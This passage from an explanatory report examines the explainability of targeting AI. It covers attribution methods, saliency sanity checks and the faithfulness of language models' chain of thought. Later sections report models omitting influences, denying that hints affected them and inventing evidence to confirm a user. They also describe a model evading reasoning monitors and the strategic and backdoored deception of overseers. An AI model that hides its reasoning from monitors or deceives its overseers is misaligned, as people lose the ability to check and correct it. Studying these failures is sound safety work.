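φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*} of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the classifier has only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*. An exact calculation needs the score for every possible group, which means 4 scores for 2 inputs, 128 for 7 and over a million for 20. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

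The 0.45 measures how much the label moved the score, not whether the label is out of date. The label would get the same share if someone had confirmed it yesterday, unless the designers also made its age an input.

It is also easy to misread. Removing the label lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, but an officer might expect a drop of 0.45. Together, the two inputs raise the score by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and Shapley's rule splits that extra 0.3 evenly between them.

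A less obvious problem is that "without the label" can be defined in different ways, since most classifiers need a value for every input. The example above treats a missing wall as no wall. Another version of SHAP averages the scores of all sites that match on the inputs still present. Suppose the database holds 1,000 sites, of which 24 have both the label and a wall, 6 have only the label, 56 have only a wall and 914 have neither. Most labelled sites have walls, so the average score of a site known only to have the label is 0.80 instead of 0.4. The average is 0.48 for a site known only to have a wall and 0.13 when nothing is known about the site. The same rule then gives the label 0.54 and the wall 0.22.

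The label now looks more than twice as important as the wall, although the two were close before and neither the classifier nor the site has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies the choice of how to fill gaps as often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation. Filling them with reference values and averaging over similar cases generally give different shares when inputs are correlated, and military features tend to occur together at military sites.

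### The smallest change that flips the output

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. To find it, software searches for an altered case *x′* that is as close as possible to the real case *x* but has a score on the other side of the threshold.

Suppose the invented classifier marks any site that scores above 0.35. Without the wall, the site would score 0.4 and stay marked. Without the label, it would score 0.3 and lose the mark. The explanation is then "not marked if the label were absent", so a reviewer with five minutes knows which fact to check. Anyone can test the explanation by deleting the label and running the classifier again. If the threshold were 0.5, though, losing either input would remove the mark, and software that displayed only one counterfactual would omit the other.

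Finding the "smallest" change requires choosing a measure of distance. For the truck near the camp, that means deciding whether a change of 10 km/h is bigger than a turn of 15 degrees. The problem is worse for images, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier is often a scatter of altered pixels too faint for a person to see. Such an explanation is accurate but doesn't help the officer. Designers can limit the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a whole vehicle from the picture, but then the answer depends on which objects they thought of.

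### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until all the weights were random. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal when that learning is removed.

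Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it. Neither method's maps changed on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its ranking of pixels by positive and negative contribution lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so an analyst could easily have accepted the map.

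In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that networks could only memorise them. The networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients still produced maps with the digits clearly visible. A simple edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A saliency method that behaves like an edge detector would trace a ship's outline whether or not the classifier had learned anything about ships.

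These are old results on networks that engineers have since replaced, and later researchers have questioned the test as well as the methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked quite different from those for a random network. The earlier failure may therefore have occurred partly because the images had only one object to highlight.

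Researchers still use the test, and some new methods fail it. SplitLRP, one of the methods proposed in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), produced almost identical maps after the network's last three layers were randomized, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00.

The measure of similarity can mislead too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, randomised a whole network and compared the maps from before and after. For the network's own built-in map, only 10.9 per cent of the most highlighted tenth of the image stayed the same, about what chance would give. Yet the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern of values, was still 0.963. That score alone would look like a clear failure. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If two maps of 100 patches are each uniform except for ten patches that are 50 per cent brighter, and the ten are completely different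 in each map, the cosine similarity is still 0.98 because the uniform background dominates the score.

RISE, the method in the submarine design, had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the same study, though its ranking of patches and its top patches also shifted. *qZACH-ViT* therefore treats RISE's good results on other measures with caution. The study used medical scans, but a navy that wanted the submarine display could run the same test on its own classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the test to software that locates objects in a scene, which is closer to what reconnaissance systems do.

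Passing the randomisation test would not be enough to show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on what a network learned and still misrepresent it. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports that maps for a weather-forecasting model collapsed completely under randomisation, as they should, yet it describes the test as necessary but not enough to establish that the maps are scientifically valid.

### Explanations that disagree

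One precaution against a wrong explanation is to get a second from a different method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always got a second explanation this way, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by running six methods on civilian classifiers trained on criminal-justice records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, rank correlation, is 1 when two methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, both applied to outlined regions of the image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to individual pixels, had a rank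 correlation of 0.001. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. Disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models and for data with more inputs, which is discouraging for military systems that combine dozens of data feeds.

When people had to choose between two conflicting explanations, they cited a method's theory or how recently it was published in about a third of their answers. In about another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and so selected for plausibility. An officer in the camp who expected an attack would likewise prefer the chart that showed the group's direction as the reason over the one that showed its size. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, twelve either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

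Sarpong and Commey reply that it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods compute different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near the case, Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline to the case, and SHAP averages over groups of inputs. The two sets of Shapley values for the label and the wall differ for the same reason, though both are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the assumptions behind it, and they offer a ten-item checklist. That would help engineers and investigators more than an officer on watch, so whoever buys the system has to pick the method that matches the officer's question and tell the officer which question it answers. Sarpong and Commey also note that an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction, and a checklist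 offers little protection against that.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the classifier so that different explanation methods agree about it. This might reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Retraining a model can also make its explanations disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers two inputs that carry nearly the same information. One training run may happen to rely on the first and the next run on the second, with equal accuracy. SHAP then reports each model correctly, but the top reason changes. If a force retrained its targeting model every month, "database label" might be the leading reason in March and "outer wall" in April for the same unaltered site. Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Averaging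 the shares over at least 25 separately trained models cut the reversals to below 1 per cent, but interchangeable inputs were then reported as ties. The averaged explanation also describes all those models together, whereas the force uses only one.

### What an attribution cannot tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a tall bar marked "speed" doesn't necessarily mean a slower vehicle would have scored lower, though the officer guarding the camp would probably read it that way.

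Suppose a classifier scores threats by speed alone, and gives an average vehicle 0.3 and one travelling at 60 km/h 0.6. SHAP must attribute the whole difference to speed, so its bar for speed shows +0.3. The score might still be rising at 60 km/h, or it might have peaked at 50 and be falling. The bar is the same in both cases, so it shows that the score is above average but not how the score would change if the vehicle slowed down.

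The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers every method that is *complete*, meaning that the shares sum to the difference between the score and its average over a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The classifier must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way far from it, as neural networks usually are. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a classifier has near a case, such as a score that rises with speed or one that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule the user applies to the shares,

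specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of recognising the first behaviour and the second. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no reading of the shares can guarantee better. The proof constructs two classifiers that behave in opposite ways near the case but differ far away by just enough to give identical shares.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since nobody trains a targeting model to confuse SHAP and a worst-case guarantee may therefore seem too strict. For one very simple family of curves, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard civilian datasets, varied one input at a time, and checked whether the shares predicted how the score changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME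 could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as bad as guessing. The image tests may make explanations look worse than they would be in use, because they treated single pixels as the inputs, whereas the submarine officer would ask about the harpoon.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution methods. Most of them describe linear models correctly, and a gradient is reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the classifier repeatedly to find out. For example, to test whether a slower truck would have raised the alarm, software can feed in the same track at 50, 40 and 30 km/h and display the three scores. This takes more computing than one pass, and the number of runs grows quickly when several inputs change together. But it answers the officer's question directly, and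 an engineer can prepare the question months before an officer needs the answer.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, whose example of the husky and the flute showed how little a heatmap can reveal, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should not have to rely on explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. In a much-cited 2019 paper, she urged developers to stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does.

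She also disputes that this usually reduces accuracy, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Results that Krishna and colleagues report for another purpose fit her claim. They tested a neural network and logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. On the criminal-justice records, which have seven inputs, both were right 84 per cent of the time. On loan applications, logistic regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the network 70 per cent, though with only 200 test cases the difference may be chance.

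Readable rules are harder to write for images and raw sensor data than for tables, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, while a column called "number of previous offences" does. Krishna and colleagues give the usual defence of complex models, that deep networks are often more accurate than simple ones. This defence is most convincing for pictures, radar and sonar, since few people would choose a readable classifier that missed more hospitals than an opaque one.

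Researchers have tried to build image networks that are easier to follow. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one in which a user can trace the output to patches of the image, and its maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. This improves on maps that a separate program draws afterwards. But Rudin's objection, which she illustrated with a picture of a husky, still applies, because the maps show which parts of the image mattered and not how the network used them.

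The camp design suggests a compromise in which neural networks find moving objects and simple rules decide when to raise an alert. Neural networks are probably the only practical way to find moving objects in wide-area video, but the alert then depends on a few quantities that any officer understands, such as the objects' number, speed, direction and distance from the perimeter. Rudin's argument is strong at that stage, because an officer can understand a rule such as "more than five people inside the outer perimeter, moving towards the camp" without SHAP bars. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB already use written rules to recommend countermeasures, although they concede that large sets of such rules are difficult to build and to extend to new situations.

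A readable second stage would also inherit the first stage's mistakes. If the network counted a herd of goats as eight people, the second stage would correctly apply its rule to the wrong number.

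## Can a language model report the reasoning behind its own answer?

Heatmaps and Shapley bars take training to read, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain English. US staff had access to Claude during the war with Iran, though it is unclear whether it ranked targets or mostly summarised reports. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that links Maven's other modules, makes them easier to operate, and does not directly recommend targets. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported early in the war that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model.

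According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, analysts can question the language models inside Maven in ordinary language. The models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections made by image-recognition software, and help develop courses of action.

If image-recognition software labels a vehicle a missile launcher and Claude passes the label on, Claude can only guess at the reasons unless the software supplied them, because it has no access to the software's internal workings. Claude could in principle say more about the reasons for a ranking or summary it produced itself. Researchers have mostly studied models explaining their own answers, almost entirely on civilian material such as exam questions, arithmetic and short puzzles.

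The question will still matter after Claude's role in Maven ends. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The label requires the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from their military products. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply their technology on classified networks.

### How a model writes its reasons

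A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Unlike a bank's computer, which is programmed to log each step as it happens, the model has no instruction to record its steps. A record of all the arithmetic would contain billions of numbers per word.

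A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Models solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate steps, and developers now train *reasoning models* to do this at length. If *x* is the question, *c* the chain, *y* the answer and *M* the model, then

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*), and then *y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

where "~" means "drawn from the probabilities that the model gives". The chain is part of the input to the answer, so it can influence the answer much as notes on paper help a person do a long sum. But the question is still part of the input too, and the model can get from question to answer by a route that the notes don't mention.

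If an officer asks for reasons only after the answer, the order is different:

*y* ~ *M*(· | *x*), and then *e* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *y*)

The explanation *e* cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer came first. It may still be true, since traces of the earlier computation remain available while the conversation continues, and the model could draw on them. But the model could instead write the reasons people usually give for such an answer, which are common in its training text. If the force has switched to a newer model since the recommendation, the officer gets an explanation from a model that didn't make the recommendation.

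### Adding a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so they introduce a reason themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a model answering a multiple-choice question. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask the same question with a hint in front of it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

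disclosure rate = switched answers whose chain mentions the hint ÷ all answers switched to the hinted option

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted option on 200, and mentions the hint in 50 of those. Its disclosure rate is 25 per cent. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the switches would have happened without the hint. If 40 were due to chance, the hint caused only 160, and the disclosure rate for those could be as high as 31 per cent.

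Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy on some sets of questions fell by as much as 36 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the biasing text shifted the answers significantly and that the models' chains of thought did not mention it. Those models are long obsolete, and their makers had not trained them to reason at length.

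Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. These included the professor's opinion, the answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that wrote that the question contained no hint, although their answers had plainly followed it. If an officer asked such a model whether an earlier note had affected its recommendation, it might falsely answer no.

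*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a test with a more favourable result. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the test used only hints about somebody's opinion, on one set of exam questions. The two findings are compatible, since a model can mention far more of the hints it uses than earlier models did and still omit most of them.

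Targeting files contain many hints. A header may call a site a naval facility, a previous reviewer may have approved it, and a colonel may have added a remark. Suppose an approval from 2024 led a model to recommend keeping a site on the list, but its chain of thought discusses only the perimeter fence and the boats nearby. As with the barracks entry, an analyst can check whether the approval changed the answer by deleting it and running the file again, several times if the answers vary. No armed force has published results from such tests, so models may disclose hints more or less often on target files than on exam questions.

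*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any explanation has to leave things out. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look again at option C, and the argument in the chain might then persuade it to choose C. The chain would be true but incomplete. Searching for the hint's words can also wrongly suggest that the hint affected the answer, because a model may mention the professor and then ignore him. The study used small models with roughly three to eight billion adjustable settings, so its results may not carry over to the much larger ones that armed forces buy.

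The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but the officer would still check the fence and the boats instead of the old approval.

### Changing the chain

Researchers can also keep the question the same and alter the model's chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain short, inserted a mistake or paraphrased it. Suppose a model writes "the convoy has 4 trucks" and a researcher changes the 4 to 40. If the final estimate stays the same, it probably did not depend on that line. *Lie to Me* concludes from this research that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the chain is built. A supplier's certificate that a model "reasons faithfully" would therefore mean little unless it described the tasks.

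The simplest test removes the model's written reasoning altogether. Lanham and colleagues argued in 2023 that if the answer stays the same, the model probably wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, their measure of faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a model to be both accurate and honest about its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the main objection, which is that a large model may keep its answer simply because it can solve the question without writing out the steps. On easy questions, the test therefore can't distinguish false reasoning from true reasoning that the model didn't need.

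For some tasks, engineers can avoid the problem by having the model translate a question into formal steps, which an ordinary program then carries out. Those steps produce the result, so that part of the explanation is faithful by construction. This would suit a calculation of fuel or flying time. *Lie to Me* notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols, and judging whether a walled compound is now a school seems to require that kind of reasoning.

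### Looking inside

The work described so far examines models only from the outside. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features influenced one another and the answer. They then suppressed some of the features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

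For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the total as near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums directly and so developed its own methods. The result is a *confabulation*, a false account of one's own reasoning given without intent to deceive. Claude could give a targeting officer the same kind of account, because its training text also contains many respectable reasons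 for ranking one military site above another.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared chains of thought that looked equally sound. The model's written steps matched its internal ones when the calculation involved the square root of 0.64. When the calculation involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

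In the most worrying case, a user said he had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The problem required the model to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. Its written steps started with the cosine and ended with 4, which made it look as if the model had confirmed the user's answer independently. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reported cosine changed to match.

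This is worse than leaving out a hint, because the chain of reasoning contains invented evidence. If an officer told a model that a building was probably a command post, the model might similarly inflate its estimate of the building's radio traffic, then conclude that the building was a command post. The officer could catch the error by comparing the estimate with the original intercepts, but not by reading the argument more carefully.

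Explanations given afterwards can also be right. In a medical example, the model was given the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used that term, but the graph contained features for it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely question changed to one about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The explanation had therefore named the real intermediate step. The graph also showed that the pregnancy counted most and the blood pressure next, which the explanation did not mention.

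Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. According to Anthropic, a person took a few hours to analyse a short prompt. A target file may run to many pages, so at present circuit tracing could at best help investigators who already knew which sentence they wanted to examine.

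### Can a model detect its own states?

When a model describes its internal state in conversation, it might be observing that state or repeating what people write about minds, and the words could be identical. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by creating states with known contents, so he could check the model's reports against them. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the network while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

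Models sometimes detected and named the planted concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but VentureBeat reports that they succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions and often added details that nobody could verify. Some models could also use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own replies from text the researchers had inserted under their name.

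The experiment shows that some self-reports do depend on what happens inside the network, which many people had doubted. It also shows that a model's failure to report an influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose there is an even chance that something improper influenced an answer, and the model detects such influences one time in five and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of an improper influence falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. Planting a concept in a network is also very artificial, so the detection rate for ordinary influences, such as an old approval in a file, could be quite different.

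Research published in July 2026 helps explain why some things are reportable and others aren't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network, it calculates

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

where *h*_ℓ is the activity at that layer and *h*_final the activity at the last layer, from which the model picks its next token. The average covers a thousand varied prompts, and all the later positions in each text. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would tend to change what the model writes, now or later. Applied to the activity at one moment, the lens produces a list of words that the model is disposed to write if the occasion arises, even if it never does.

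The researchers then edited these patterns. When Claude was asked to think of a sport and name it, it was about to answer "soccer". The researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, and Claude named rugby. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Changing it to "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Claude's reports and its reasoning therefore drew on the same patterns, at least in these cases.

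But those patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. However, it could do almost no multi-step reasoning, and its summaries were worse than those of a much smaller model. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the patterns, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

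If this holds for other models, a model may be better able to explain a conclusion that took several steps than a quick classification. It might be able to report why it inferred that two units were about to join up. If it sorted 5,000 intercepts into "relevant" and "not relevant", most of that work may never have reached the part of its processing that it can put into words. The comparison with military tasks is speculative, and Anthropic developed the lens on its own models. The lens is also approximate. It mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so "missile" is easier to find than "former barracks converted into a clinic".

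The same researchers tried training that acts on these patterns. They taught a model to state certain ethical principles if it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the patterns the training had implanted largely reversed the improvement. Training a model in what to say about itself can therefore change how it reasons. However, the researchers rewarded the model for stating principles they had chosen, not for describing its computation correctly. To train for accuracy, they would need many examples in which they already knew the true explanation. Planted hints can supply some of these, and circuit tracing can supply a few more.

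### Reasoning that has to be written down

Many researchers who accept all these failures still want to keep chains of thought and read them. Tomek Korbak and a large group of colleagues, including people from several leading AI companies, argued for this in mid-2025. According to Gizmodo's summary, they consider the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work on each token. If a task needs a longer sequence of steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to store intermediate results in the text it is writing. For a hard enough task, the chain of thought must then contain some of the actual work. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, but it could hardly schedule 300 aircraft sorties that way. They also observed that models tend to write out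 their reasoning even when they don't need to, but this tendency is less dependable because further training could remove it.

This shifts attention from faithfulness to *monitorability*, the extent to which an observer can infer something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *Lie to Me* explains that a chain of thought can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor, and that the amount omitted varies sharply between model families. A rambling, incomplete chain might still be easy to monitor if it contains the line "the 2024 review already cleared this".

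The capacity argument explains the results of the hint test fairly well. Accepting a professor's answer requires no working, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The test therefore measures small influences and provides little evidence about whether a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without any trace in its text.

That is reassuring for safety researchers who worry mainly about long plans. A targeting officer has more reason to worry about small influences, such as a label, a date or somebody's earlier approval. The Minab strike required only an entry labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility", not elaborate reasoning by anyone.

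### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in monitorability substantial.

OpenAI had Astra carry out tasks and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer questions about what Astra had done. Sol saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions and final answers, or all of these. Some tests were versions of the hint test, in which Sol had to say whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer. Sol's score depended on both identifying real cases and ruling out the others.

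Sol did worse with Astra than with Astra's predecessor at most chain lengths when it read only the chain of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains and more often wrote almost nothing or nothing at all. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra's chains were longer. An armed force that set the model to think briefly to save time would therefore have less reasoning to read.

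Even Astra's longer chains of reasoning did not always reveal what had influenced its answers. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the planted change shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent. If the opinion came from a commander instead of a patient, a model would produce a seemingly independent argument for what the commander already believed. However, Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the planted change more often than its predecessor's did. Other research cited in *Lie to Me* suggests that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it displays. An investigator would therefore benefit from keeping both the reasoning and the answer.

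Astra also got better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that a model may now manage tasks about ten times longer this way, measured by how long they take people. The capacity argument still holds, but fewer tasks are now hard enough for it to apply.

Further tests measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its chain with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then correctly identified an official once known as the "masked man on the white horse". A reader could not have told from the chain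 how Astra reached that answer.

Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI's testers told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a task in unrelated text. The ceramic mug example does not contradict this finding, because remembering a historical figure takes no written steps.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chains of thought to a significant degree during training, and quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause the improvement. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a network can repeat internal steps before writing anything, and that this makes its traces less legible. If developers adopted such designs widely, models would have less need to write down intermediate results, and the capacity argument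 would weaken further.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, with another of its models as the reader, and none involved military work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, but concedes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The company says it will not accept a further fall in monitorability past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

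An armed force that adopts each new model within weeks of its release could replace a model whose reasoning it can partly read with a more capable one whose reasoning it mostly can't. It could check for this itself before switching. It would add a colonel's opinion to 200 old target files, run both models with and without the opinion, and count how often each model's recommendation changed and how often its reasoning mentioned the colonel.

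## Could a system deceive the people or programs it explains itself to?

By counting how often a model's reasoning leaves out a colonel's opinion, an armed force could learn how far it can rely on that reasoning, but not why the opinion was missing. The model may have had no access to what influenced it, or its training may have favoured better-sounding reasons. It may also have left the colonel out because mentioning him would have led somebody to reject the recommendation. Each of these faults needs a different fix, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has demonstrated the last one.

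### Four causes of one false reason

Suppose an officer asks why a warehouse is third on a target list, and the model replies that vehicle traffic there has tripled since Monday. The traffic did triple, but it had no effect on the ranking. The warehouse is third because it was third on last week's list.

The reply could be a confabulation, like Claude's claim to have carried the 1. People confabulate too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain lesions who sincerely give false reasons for what they did. It also cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which healthy people did much the same when explaining why they preferred one item to another.

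A model can confabulate even while admitting a mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged the ages of writers and then explained their errors. One model used a word beginning with "stereotyp" in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning. But the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it, so frankly admitting an error is poor evidence that a model has identified its cause.

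The second possible cause is training. If people who rated the model's replies preferred reasons that cited something recent and visible, the model may have learned to give such reasons whether or not they were true.

In strategic deception, the model would cause the false belief because the belief served its goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the misleading output for that reason. Here, the objective might be to get the list approved, and the model would cite the traffic because it expected the officer to reject a site copied from last week.

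Finally, the false reason may come from someone else. A supplier could instruct the model never to mention earlier lists, perhaps to hide a known fault. An enemy could plant text in a document the model was likely to read. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares a model in this position to a person reading out a misleading script, because the strategy came from the script's writer. He also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. A buyer therefore can't assume that its own training would remove deceptive behaviour that a dishonest supplier had put in.

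More simply, an enemy can also drive trucks in and out of the warehouse. If the model then ranks the warehouse highly because of the traffic, an explanation that cites the traffic is faithful, but the officer is still wrong about the building.

### Rewarding the explanation people like

Developers finish training a language model partly by having people judge its replies and adjusting the model to make approved replies more likely. Raters can tell whether an explanation is clear, relevant and convincing, and they may be able to confirm that traffic at the warehouse tripled. But they can't see what determined the ranking, so they can't reward an explanation for describing it faithfully.

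Suppose the model gives the true reason half the time and the traffic reason half the time. Raters approve of the traffic reason in 80 per cent of cases and the true one in 40 per cent, because copying last week's list sounds careless. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the probability of an explanation *e* by its approval rate and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

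new P(*e*) = P(*e*) × approval(*e*) ÷ sum of P × approval over all the explanations

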